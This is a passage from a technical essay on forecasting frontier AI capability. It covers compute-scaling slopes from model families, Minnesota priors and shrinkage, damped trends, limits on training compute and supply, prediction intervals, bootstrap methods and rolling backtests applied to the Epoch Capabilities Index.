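Developers often release several sizes of a model at the same time, with the same algorithms and data. The slope of capability against compute across these sizes therefore measures the effect of compute alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds the following slopes, converted here to gains per tenfold increase in compute. The ECI figures are rough and are based on the two models that fix the ECI scale.

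| Family | Capability units | Approximate ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 7 |

With the average slope, frontier capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed fixed, compared with a total rise of 0.55 units a year. But the paper's range for the 0.3 estimate is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share of progress that does not depend on compute could be from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

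Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same idea to METR's time horizon. They use Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two open-weight families. They inferred most horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted

log horizon = constant for each family and benchmark + γ log compute

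to 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. One slope for all groups accounted for 90.6% of the variation within them. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use more compute. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. The slope γ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

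To turn this into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues need to know what happens to algorithms when compute slows down. They assume that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute developers use for experiments. In the long run,

growth in algorithmic efficiency = θ × growth in experimental compute

The paper also assumes that experimental and training compute grow in proportion. If both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at rate γ(1 + θ)g, so halving g halves the horizon's growth rate. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for θ at OpenAI, which implies that algorithms contribute almost as much to horizon growth as training compute does. The main forecast does not depend on this estimate, because it needs only the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth in OpenAI's history.

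In regression terms, they set the time coefficient d to zero and attribute all progress to compute, directly or through experiments. If algorithms instead kept improving at their old pace, and θ is 0.95, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about a quarter rather than a half.

The paper applies its model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as it would if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

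The authors do not consider the evidence from two families decisive. The 30 points include the same models scored on several benchmarks, so they carry less information than 30 separate models would. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits slightly better than the line, and it lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven. The largest Llama 3.1 model used less than a tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute, so applying the slope to current frontier models already requires extrapolation.

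The two papers on model families also disagree about the data. Whitfill and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 because they believe these families involved little distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses Qwen 2.5 only in a version of its analysis that includes distilled models, and it describes its low slope for Llama 3.1 as suspicious but unexplained. Distillation would make small models look too capable for their compute and flatten the slope. That paper's conversion from capability to time horizon gives a γ of 0.44 for Llama 3.1, close to 0.45, but 0.66 and 0.74 for the two older LLaMA families.

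The assumption about algorithms is the most open to dispute. Whitfill and colleagues state that it rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up research without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, so that halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if METR is right that Anthropic's recent speedup came mostly from using AI in research, capability growth at Anthropic is no longer proportional to compute growth.

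For the ECI, a forecaster can take a compute coefficient from the model families instead of estimating it from 11 quarters. Suppose compute growth falls from 5-fold to 2-fold a year, a drop of 0.4 on the log₁₀ scale. At 7 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, ECI growth would fall from 14 points a year to about 9.6–11.2 if algorithms kept improving at their old pace. If ECI growth were instead proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it would fall to 6 points a year. The assumption about algorithms therefore affects the forecast more than the exact coefficient does.

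### Inference compute and reinforcement learning

The borrowed coefficients come from models that do not reason at length before answering, and they mainly describe pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Scores now also depend on the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the results, and for inference, when the model answers. Reasoning models use far more inference compute. A full regression would need a separate term for each of these two uses, but developers of closed models rarely publish either amount. When these inputs are left out, the time term absorbs their effect if they grow steadily, while the coefficient on pre-training compute absorbs it if they grow together with pre-training compute.

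GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with much less training compute, which shows that pre-training compute can be a poor predictor of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares GPT-5 with Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, performed about as well and used roughly five times as much compute. Attributing that difference to a month of algorithmic progress would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

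Adding reinforcement learning to the total FLOP count does not fully solve the problem. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. They therefore perform fewer operations per hour than in pre-training, so a FLOP count understates how much chip time reinforcement learning uses. There is also no reason to expect an operation used for reinforcement learning to raise capability by the same amount as one used for pre-training.

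A model's capability can depend partly on compute used to train other models. A developer may train a new model on text generated by an older one, or distil a large model into a smaller one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that OpenAI could have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case the compute for o3's own training run would understate the total behind its score.

Inference compute differs from the other inputs because testers and users can change it after training. The same model can get different scores depending on how long it is allowed to reason and how many attempts it gets. Costa notes that testing with a fixed amount of inference compute can understate systems' capabilities or change their ranking. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the models' inference compute. When they included these models, frontier progress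 depended less on training compute, although training compute remained the largest factor.

A broader measure avoids some of these problems. For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's total research and development compute, which includes experiments and all stages of training but excludes inference. They had to estimate it from tax filings, spending data and guesses about which chips the company used. Such a series has only about one value a year, or eight from 2018 to 2025, which is enough to estimate a ratio of two growth rates but not to fit the regression with lags.

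## Adding information from outside the series

Fourteen quarters of data are too few to estimate momentum, a changing growth rate and the effect of compute. Forecasters can partly compensate with prior beliefs about the coefficients, models with fewer parameters to estimate, data on chips and construction, or other measures of capability. Each of these adds its own assumption, and some of these assumptions affect the forecast more than the data do.

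### Priors and shrinkage

A prior is a probability distribution the forecaster assigns to a coefficient before looking at the data. Combining the prior with the data pulls, or shrinks, the estimate towards the centre of the prior.

The usual choice in economic forecasting is the Minnesota prior. Litterman (1986), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, bases it on the belief that most economic series behave roughly like random walks. For a single series with several lags, it sets

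φ₁ ~ N(1, λ²)

φⱼ ~ N(0, (λ/j)²) for j = 2, 3, …

where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. A smaller λ means stronger shrinkage. Because the standard deviation is λ/j, older lags need stronger evidence to matter. The constant gets no informative prior. In a vector autoregression, the lags of other variables also have priors with mean zero, and Litterman made their standard deviations five times smaller, after adjusting for units.

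A forecaster who uses this prior does not have to cut off the lags at a fixed number. Litterman argues that a cut-off also expresses a belief, and an odd one, because it allows the last included lag to have any coefficient but requires the next lag's coefficient to be exactly zero.

If the prior and the estimate are both normal, the combined estimate is an average weighted by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. For a prior with mean m₀ and standard deviation τ, and an estimate m̂ with standard error s,

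combined estimate = (m₀/τ² + m̂/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

The AR(2) fitted to the ECI gave momentum of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.30. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this becomes

(0/0.04 + 0.56/0.09) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.09) = 6.22/36.1 = 0.17

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17, so momentum could easily be zero. The next table gives results for different priors. Its last column shows how far a 4-point surprise eventually raises the forecast, calculated as 4/(1 − momentum).

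| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Momentum | Eventual effect of a 4-point surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (lag left out) | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 6.5 |
| No prior | – | 0.56 | 9.1 |

Shrinkage also makes the forecast less dependent on any single episode. Leaving out the last two quarters of 2024 changes the unshrunk estimate from 0.56 to −0.07. With the prior standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate changes only from 0.17 to −0.02.

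Litterman got the best forecasts with λ = 0.2, which gives lag 2 a standard deviation of 0.1. That setting should be checked before it is used on the ECI. Applied to both lags of the AR(2), it gives φ₁ = 1.08 and φ₂ = −0.04, which removes almost all the momentum but makes the model explosive, because the coefficients add up to 1.04. The model then puts the record at about 222 points in the second quarter of 2029, against 194 for the random walk with drift. A standard deviation of 0.2 around φ₁ = 1 is much too wide to prevent this, since a sum only 0.04 above 1 greatly changes a three-year forecast. Fixing the level coefficient at 1 and putting the prior on momentum alone avoids the problem. In that version, the prior shrinks the momentum estimate from 0.55 (standard error 0.24) to 0.23.

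Litterman tested the value of a prior on samples as short as the ECI record. In each of 3,000 rounds, he simulated a variable that depended on six predictors, with the first usually the most important and the last the least. He then measured how far each method's coefficients were from the true ones. These are the mean squared errors with 13 observations.

| Method | Predictors explain 27% of variation | 60% | 97% |
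|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all six predictors | 4.23 | 1.06 | 0.042 |
| Least squares, best fixed number of predictors | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.042 |
| Least squares, predictors chosen by tests | 1.87 | 0.66 | 0.055 |
| Correct prior | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.034 |
| Prior with four times the correct variance | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.047 |

In the ECI example, the last step explains about 35% of the variation in the next one, so the first column is the most relevant. In that column, even the badly scaled prior did better than every version of least squares. But that prior was too wide and had the correct mean, so the simulation does not measure how much harm a prior with the wrong mean would do.

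### Trends that drift or fade

Another way to save observations is to use a model with fewer free lags and a more explicit trend. The local linear trend has a level ℓₜ and a slope bₜ, both of which can change:

yₜ = ℓₜ + eₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + ζₜ

Here eₜ is measurement noise, ηₜ shifts the level permanently and ζₜ shifts the growth rate permanently. The model is a random walk with drift if ζₜ and eₜ are always zero, and a fixed straight line with noise if ηₜ and ζₜ are always zero.

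The central forecast h quarters ahead is ℓₜ + hbₜ, a straight line from the latest estimated level and slope. The slope shocks mostly affect the spread around it, because each one changes every later step. If they have standard deviation s_b, their contribution to the forecast variance is

s_b² × (h − 1)h(2h − 1)/6

For h = 12 the multiplier is 506. Suppose s_b is 0.3 points a quarter, so that after a year the annual growth rate has typically changed by 2.4 points. The slope shocks alone then produce a spread of 6.7 points after three years, which raises the total from the random walk's 7.5 to about 10. Fourteen quarters of data are too few to distinguish an s_b of 0.3 from zero, and software often returns exactly zero for such a series. The forecaster therefore has to choose s_b or give it a prior.

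The damped trend makes growth fade. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, gives the forecast as

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ℓₜ + (ψ + ψ² + … + ψʰ)bₜ

with the damping parameter written here as ψ (psi). The method updates the level and slope after each observation:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + ψbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)ψbₜ₋₁

The weights α and β, both between 0 and 1, control how quickly the level and slope respond to new data. The forecast grows forever when ψ = 1 and levels off towards a ceiling of ℓₜ + bₜψ/(1 − ψ) when ψ is below 1. If the ECI forecast starts from 161.3 points and the average growth since early 2024, small changes in ψ affect it greatly.

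| ψ | Forecast for Q2 2029 | Growth by then, points a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | 15.3 | None |
| 0.98 | 202 | 12.0 | 349 |
| 0.95 | 195 | 8.3 | 234 |
| 0.90 | 186 | 4.3 | 196 |

Gardner and McKenzie, in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 series and found that it improved on linear trends, especially for forecasts far ahead. According to *7.2 Trend methods*, a textbook section, undamped trends tend to forecast too much growth at long horizons. *Why the damped trend works* suggests that damping does well because fitting it amounts to choosing automatically among simpler models, from a random walk to a fixed trend.

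This is weaker support for the ECI than it looks. The record has sped up since 2023 and does not yet contain any evidence that ψ is below 1, so choosing 0.95 means relying on how other kinds of series have behaved.

For compute, growth that fades to zero is implausible while chips keep improving. A better version fades towards a slower rate:

growth after h periods = g∞ + ψʰ(g₀ − g∞)

where g₀ is current growth and g∞ is the long-run rate, both measured in logarithms. The compute series has never grown at the slower rate, so g∞ has to come from somewhere else.

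### The parts of compute growth

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times how fast each one runs, times the length of the run. If these factors face different limits, a forecaster can project them separately. In the same analysis that produced the resampled compute trend, Epoch AI fitted a growth rate to each factor for models in the top 10 by compute since 2018.

| Part | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth in logs |
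|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The product of the three growth rates is 3.6-fold a year, while the trend fitted directly to training compute is 4.17-fold. The difference is due to missing data. Developers may disclose the number of chips for one model and the training time for another, so Epoch AI estimated each rate from a different set of models. Among models with data on all three parts, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is not significantly different from 4.17. Epoch AI left out a fourth part, how fully the chips are used, because it had estimates for only 22 models and utilization in those grew just 1.1-fold a year.

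If training time stopped increasing and the other parts kept their pace, compute would grow 1.41 × 1.69 = 2.4-fold a year, or about 13-fold over three years instead of 48-fold. The missing data make this slower rate uncertain too. Dividing the directly fitted growth of 4.17-fold a year by the 1.53-fold growth in training time gives 2.7-fold a year, or 20-fold over three years. As a rough check, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year.

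### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer that trains for too long will lose to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Suppose the two together improve at a continuous rate r a year. A run of T years uses hardware and methods that are T years old when it ends, so its effective compute is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

This is largest at T = 1/r. If algorithms improve 3-fold and chips 1.35-fold a year, r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

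Epoch AI gets the same figure from those rates, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. It estimates that training time for frontier language models grows 1.4-fold a year and would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. If that rate were 6-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit would be under six months, so AI systems that speed up research would also lower the limit.

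Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a cap of one year and estimates that training durations will reach it in about March 2029. It gives two different 90% intervals for that date, one from 2026 to 2036 and one from February 2028 to November 2030, so the date deserves little weight. It also estimates that language models' training compute grows 3.2-fold a year with training time held fixed, compared with 4.8-fold for their actual compute.

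If the limit arrived in May 2027, six months into a three-year forecast, compute would grow about 17-fold at the component rates. But developers could respond by adding chips faster or training across several sites. Both GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than one cluster. A forecaster should therefore assign a probability to the end of longer runs rather than treat it as a fixed break in the series.

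### Spending, chips and construction

How far developers can add chips instead depends on their budgets and on chip supply. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the 5-fold annual growth in training compute for frontier language models. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, through better chip performance per dollar.

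*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, makes this argument with a slightly lower rate. It estimates that the compute of frontier training systems grows 3.55-fold a year and would grow only 1.4-fold a year once funding levels off. A commenter instead estimates growth by multiplying chip efficiency, chip production and the share of chips that one run uses. This gives almost the same rate for the next three years, 3.4-fold a year, but the commenter expects chip production to keep rising and puts the later rate at 1.56-fold. After ten years at the slower rates, the two projections of compute would differ by a factor of three. We can't tell from past compute which slower rate is right, because neither has applied yet.

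Total supply already grows more slowly than frontier training compute. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, although Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown. Leading developers can outgrow supply only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the computing power in operation. If they start at 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. These estimates are tentative, but developers can't outgrow supply at such a rate indefinitely, because their share can't exceed 100%.

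Compute spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that it is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. The companies that build most data centres have less room to increase their spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 analysis in which five of them were on course for capital spending above their operating cash flow by the third quarter. An August analysis on the same page uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

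Data on construction give the most specific warning of a departure from the trend. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so satellite images and permits show much of the capacity that will open in the next two years. Epoch AI fitted a line to the ten sites and expansions that set a record for computing capacity between August 2024 and May 2026, and found that the record grew 3.3-fold a year. Extending that line to July 2027 gives a largest site equivalent to about 2.9 million Nvidia H100 chips. But Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, now at 1.5 million, until the second half of 2027. It then expects a return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion reaching 3.7 million by January 2028.

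An autoregression fitted to past records would miss both the pause and the recovery. Worse, if the analyst refitted it in mid-2027, it might project a permanent slowdown just before the record jumped. But the plan is only a guide to training compute, because companies can delay sites, connect several of them or use one site for many purposes.

A developer can also change how it divides its compute between final training runs and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. A company that spends a tenth on final runs could double their compute without buying more chips by moving another tenth from experiments.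 It could also shrink its final runs while its total compute grows, so supply limits training compute only loosely over a year or two. The estimates cover spending, and experiments often use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of actual operations may be higher.

To use this evidence, a forecaster can set a path for log compute that changes at stated dates, then forecast capability conditional on that path. *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions* (Doan, Litterman and Sims) describes this kind of conditional forecast for economic data.

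### Pooling measures of capability

Other capability measures could also add observations. The ECI is already a pool, since it stitches together benchmarks of widely differing difficulty. A forecaster could go further and model the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and other scores together:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + cᵢfₜ + uᵢₜ

where fₜ is the shared frontier in quarter t, aᵢ and cᵢ convert it to the units of measure i, and uᵢₜ is that measure's own error. Growth rates in different units need this conversion before anyone can average them. Momentum has no units, so a forecaster could pool its estimates directly, for example by assuming that the true values for all the measures lie close together.

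The gain depends on how far the errors are independent. If k measures have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent measures. Four measures with r = 0.7 are worth 1.3, and no number of further measures with the same correlation could raise that above 1.43.

The correlation is likely to be high. Two indices can include the same benchmark, so a leaked or faulty test distorts both. The measures also score the same models, so a model tuned for mathematics and coding tests will do unusually well on several of them at once, and an analyst could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

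Even perfect measures would all track the same frontier, so combining them cannot average out the variation in its progress. Suppose quarterly progress has a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measure adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points to each quarterly change. The measured changes then have a standard deviation of 2.5 points with one measure and 2.1 with the average of four. Adding more measures brings this closer to 2 but never below it. All of them would record the same quiet 2023 and the same jump in late 2024. Pooling therefore helps to establish where the frontier is now, but adds little evidence on whether shocks persist or how often the growth rate changes. A forecaster needs a longer history or evidence from other technologies to answer those questions.

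### Does the prior decide the result?

The main objection to using outside information is that the forecast may just reflect the forecaster's own assumptions. In the momentum example, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 69% of the weight, and the 12 target quarters get 31%. A forecaster can choose 0.5 to get a large response to the next surprise, or 0.1 to get a small one.

Tightening the prior from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.1 gives quite different answers with 14 quarters of data, but it made little difference in Litterman's own results, which used far more data. His model of the American economy had 43 coefficients in each equation and used quarterly observations from 1948 onward. Without a prior, its forecasts of output growth for 1971 to 1975 had average errors 1.20 times those of a no-change forecast. The ratio was 0.70 with λ at 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2, and 0.76 with λ at 0.1.

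Analysts often use the data to set the tightness of the prior. *Large Hybrid Time-Varying Parameter VARs* (2022) cites several papers in which this substantially improved forecasts. But the result can depend on the criterion they use. In *Subspace Shrinkage in Conjugate Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (2021), one common criterion led to much stronger shrinkage than another, especially in smaller models.

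The ECI record is too short for either to help. Among priors with a mean of 0, the one that makes the estimate of 0.56 most probable has a standard deviation of about 0.47, but the estimate is less than twice as probable under that prior as it is assuming no momentum. If late 2024 is excluded, the best-fitting standard deviation is zero.

But leaving out the prior does not remove the judgement. Dropping the lag is the same as setting the prior standard deviation to zero, and estimating its coefficient freely is the same as setting it to infinity. Those are the first and last rows of the momentum table, and their results differ more than those of any two priors between them. A stated prior at least lets a reader who disagrees substitute another number and see what changes. For momentum, a fair report would show the forecast with prior standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

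Beliefs about supply are easier to test because they imply separate predictions. If a data centre much larger than Colossus 2 opens before July 2027, or frontier training runs pass nine months and keep getting longer, the forecaster will know, before it shows in the capability scores, that the assumed path for compute was too low.

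## Making forecast intervals and testing them on past data

A forecast of the ECI record needs a range as well as a central value. A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome 19 times out of 20, so a forecaster can later check whether it did. Outcomes differ from the central forecast for five reasons:

- Future shocks: a developer releases an unusually strong model, or nobody beats the record for a quarter.
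- Estimated coefficients: 13 steps determine the growth rate only roughly.
- Choice of model: two models can fit the past about equally well and extend it differently.
- Future breaks: growth may speed up or slow down for good.
- Measurement: the scores are estimates, and Epoch AI revises them.

The usual formulas cover only the first two. The other three require judgement, and published intervals often leave them out.

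### The random-walk interval

In a random walk with drift μ, the value h quarters after the last observation is

yₜ₊ₕ = yₜ + hμ + εₜ₊₁ + … + εₜ₊ₕ

Nobody knows μ, so the forecaster uses μ̂, the average of the last m steps, and forecasts yₜ + hμ̂. The error is then

error = h(μ − μ̂) + (εₜ₊₁ + … + εₜ₊ₕ)

Each shock has variance σ², so the h future shocks together have variance hσ². The average of m past steps has variance σ²/m, and multiplying the average by h multiplies its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

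Var(error) = σ²(h + h²/m)

The ECI example has σ = 2.18 and m = 13. For the second quarter of 2027, h is 4, and the standard deviation of the error is 2.18 × √(4 + 16/13) = 5.0 points. Because σ is an estimate, the 95% interval uses Student's t distribution with m − 1 = 12 degrees of freedom, which has a multiplier of 2.18 instead of the normal distribution's 1.96. (The match with σ is a coincidence.) The interval is therefore 172.2 ± 10.9.

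Because of the h² term, uncertainty about the growth rate matters more in longer forecasts. One year ahead, future shocks contribute 4 to the bracket and error in the estimated drift contributes 1.2. Three years ahead, the contributions are 12 and 11.1. The spread of 7.5 points given earlier for a three-year random-walk forecast covered only the shocks. Adding the drift error raises it to 10.5 points.

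The formula also allows values that a record series cannot take. One quarter ahead, the interval runs from 159.1 to 169.0, but the record is already 161.3 and cannot fall if existing scores stay fixed. The lower end of the interval should therefore be 161.3.

### Five forecasts from the same 14 values

The table extends the models fitted earlier. The ± figures are 95% intervals from standard formulas. The two autoregressions have no equally simple formula, so their intervals would have to come from simulation.

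| Model | Q3 2026 | Q2 2027 | Q2 2028 | Q2 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 164.0 ± 4.9 | 172.2 ± 10.9 | 183.1 ± 17.1 | 194.1 ± 22.8 |
| Straight line | 162.8 ± 7.9 | 172.0 ± 8.6 | 184.4 ± 9.7 | 196.7 ± 11.0 |
| AR(2) | 164.5 | 173.8 | 185.4 | 196.4 |
| Random walk, drift since Q1 2024 | 165.1 ± 4.0 | 176.6 ± 9.0 | 191.9 ± 14.6 | 207.2 ± 19.9 |
| AR(1) | 165.4 | 178.9 | 200.3 | 226.4 |

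One year ahead, the central forecasts differ by 7 points, which is less than the random walk's margin of error. Three years ahead, they differ by 32 points, and the AR(1) forecast is well outside the random walk's interval. The straight line's interval hardly widens because its formula assumes independent errors around a fixed trend, but the residuals don't fit that assumption. The post-break interval is narrower than the full random walk's, despite using fewer steps, because it leaves out the quiet year of 2023 and assumes that no similar year will follow.

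A forecast can account for uncertainty about the choice of model by averaging over several models. The total variance is then the average variance within the models plus the variance between their central forecasts. The five forecasts for the second quarter of 2028 have a standard deviation of 6.4 points around their mean. If each model also had the random walk's standard deviation of 7.8 points, the combined standard deviation would be √(7.8² + 6.4²), or 10.1 points. This calculation weights the models equally, which gives the explosive AR(1) more weight than most forecasters would, so a forecaster should state the weights.

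Breaks in the trend and measurement errors can also cause large forecast errors. The 2024 break changed growth by about 14 points a year. A change half that size, midway through a two-year forecast, would move the final value by 7 points. An error in the last observed score affects both the starting point and the drift of the random walk. If GPT-5.5 Pro's score is 1 point too high, the forecast for the second quarter of 2028 is 1 + 8/13 ≈ 1.6 points too high.

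### Resampling without losing the autocorrelation

Many AI forecasts get their ranges from a bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from the data with replacement, refits the trend, and repeats this thousands of times. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) did this with METR's time horizons. It fitted a line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon of frontier models since 2023, which gave a doubling time of 129 days, and resampled the AI models 10,000 times. On this trend, the 50% horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) in September 2027, with a 5th to 95th percentile range from April 2027 to February 2028.

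That range reflects only variation in which of the selected models each sample includes. When Malo and colleagues start the same fit in 2019, the date moves to November 2028, nine months after the end of the first range. They state that the bands leave out uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

Drawing models one at a time also treats their errors as independent. But several neighbouring models may be above or below the trend together, and these runs could have fallen in different years. Independent draws almost never produce such runs. For the straight line through the ECI record, redrawing the quarters independently gives a standard error of about 0.85 points a year, almost the same as the uncorrected 0.84. If the record is a random walk, the true standard error is 2.6.

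A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive observations, such as four quarterly steps, and joins them into an artificial history. This preserves the correlation within each block but breaks it at the joins. For the average ECI step, independent draws give a standard error of 2.3 points a year and blocks of four give about 2.9, while the earlier correction for autocorrelation gave 4.4. Longer blocks would preserve more correlation, but the 13 steps contain only ten overlapping blocks of four, and half include at least one of the two large steps from late 2024.

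A residual bootstrap relies on a fitted model instead. The analyst fits an AR(2), for example, and uses its residuals as estimates of the shocks. The analyst then draws from these residuals independently and feeds the draws through the equation to build each artificial history. Because the equation restores the correlation, a residual bootstrap can generate long runs from few data. But errors in the model carry over to every artificial history. In short series, for example, the fitted coefficients tend to understate persistence, so the artificial histories do too. Fitted residuals are also smaller than the true shocks. With 12 target quarters and three coefficients, an analyst can correct for this by multiplying the residuals by √(12/9), or about 1.15.

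With either method, after refitting the model to an artificial history, the analyst still has to forecast from the actual last value and add newly drawn future shocks to produce a prediction interval. Without those shocks, the result is a confidence band for the trend line, which shows where the line might be but not how far the next record might fall from it.

### Checking the first forecasts

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, allows a first check of the third-quarter forecasts. Lee's score of 166 for Astra comes from a newer edition of the index, and by August Epoch AI had revised the second-quarter record from 161.3 to 162.5. The table therefore repeats the forecasts using the August scores. The error is Astra's score minus the forecast.

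| Model | Forecast, July scores | Error | Forecast, August scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 164.0 | 2.0 | 165.3 | 0.7 |
| Straight line | 162.8 | 3.2 | 163.1 | 2.9 |
| AR(2) | 164.5 | 1.5 | 166.3 | −0.3 |
| Random walk, drift since Q1 2024 | 165.1 | 0.9 | 166.5 | −0.5 |
| AR(1) | 165.4 | 0.6 | 167.0 | −1.0 |

The AR(1) comes closest with the July scores and the AR(2) with the August scores. If Astra's score were 167 instead of 166, the AR(1) would come closest with both. Epoch AI's own pages have disagreed by well over one point this autumn, so we can't use this test to rank the models. The test is weak evidence against the straight line, which has the largest error either way, but 166 is still inside the line's interval.

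The fourth quarter has been harder to forecast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. The random walk's fourth-quarter forecast from the July scores is 166.8 ± 7.2, so 174 is at the top of its interval. The post-break version gives 168.9 ± 5.9, and the highest of the five forecasts, from the AR(1), is 169.7. The new record exceeds the random walk's central forecast for the middle of 2027.

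Some of the gap may come from the index's change to a Bayesian model in November. If the change added 2 points to recent scores, which is the difference between two pages' figures for Claude Fable 5.1, the comparable score would be 172 and all five forecasts would still be too low. The jump also isn't confined to one developer, since Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the index. A proper check would be to download the November edition, remove everything after June 2026, refit the models and compare their forecasts with the records that followed.

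### Rolling backtests

A single outcome is weak evidence of how well a method forecasts, so a rolling backtest tests the method at many past dates. The forecaster fits the model only to data up to the end of a past quarter, forecasts from there, and records the error, then moves forward one quarter and repeats.

The model's errors should be compared with those of a baseline. The simplest baseline forecasts no change, but for a growing series, a random walk with drift is harder to beat. If a more complicated model cannot beat both, its extra coefficients are not justified. The next table shows this comparison for the ECI example, with the first forecast made at the end of the second quarter of 2024.

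| Method | Average miss, one quarter ahead (8 forecasts) | Average miss, four quarters ahead (5 forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| Random walk, drift from all past steps | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Random walk, drift from last four steps | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Straight line | 4.2 | 9.4 |

One quarter ahead, the straight line did worse than assuming no progress. All eight of its forecasts were too low because growth had sped up and the line was fitted to the whole history. A random walk starts each forecast from the latest record, so it recovers more quickly. Estimating the drift from a short window of recent steps did not help on average. It adapted sooner to the faster growth of 2024, but then projected the large steps of late 2024 into 2025.

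A backtest should also measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. The random walk's 95% interval contained seven of the eight one-quarter outcomes and four of the five four-quarter outcomes. Both misses came from forecasts made in the second quarter of 2024, just before the first reasoning models. If the true coverage were only 70%, the intervals from eight independent forecasts would still contain seven or more of the outcomes about 25% of the time, so these results cannot confirm the 95% figure. The forecaster should also report the interval's width, since a wide enough interval would contain every outcome.

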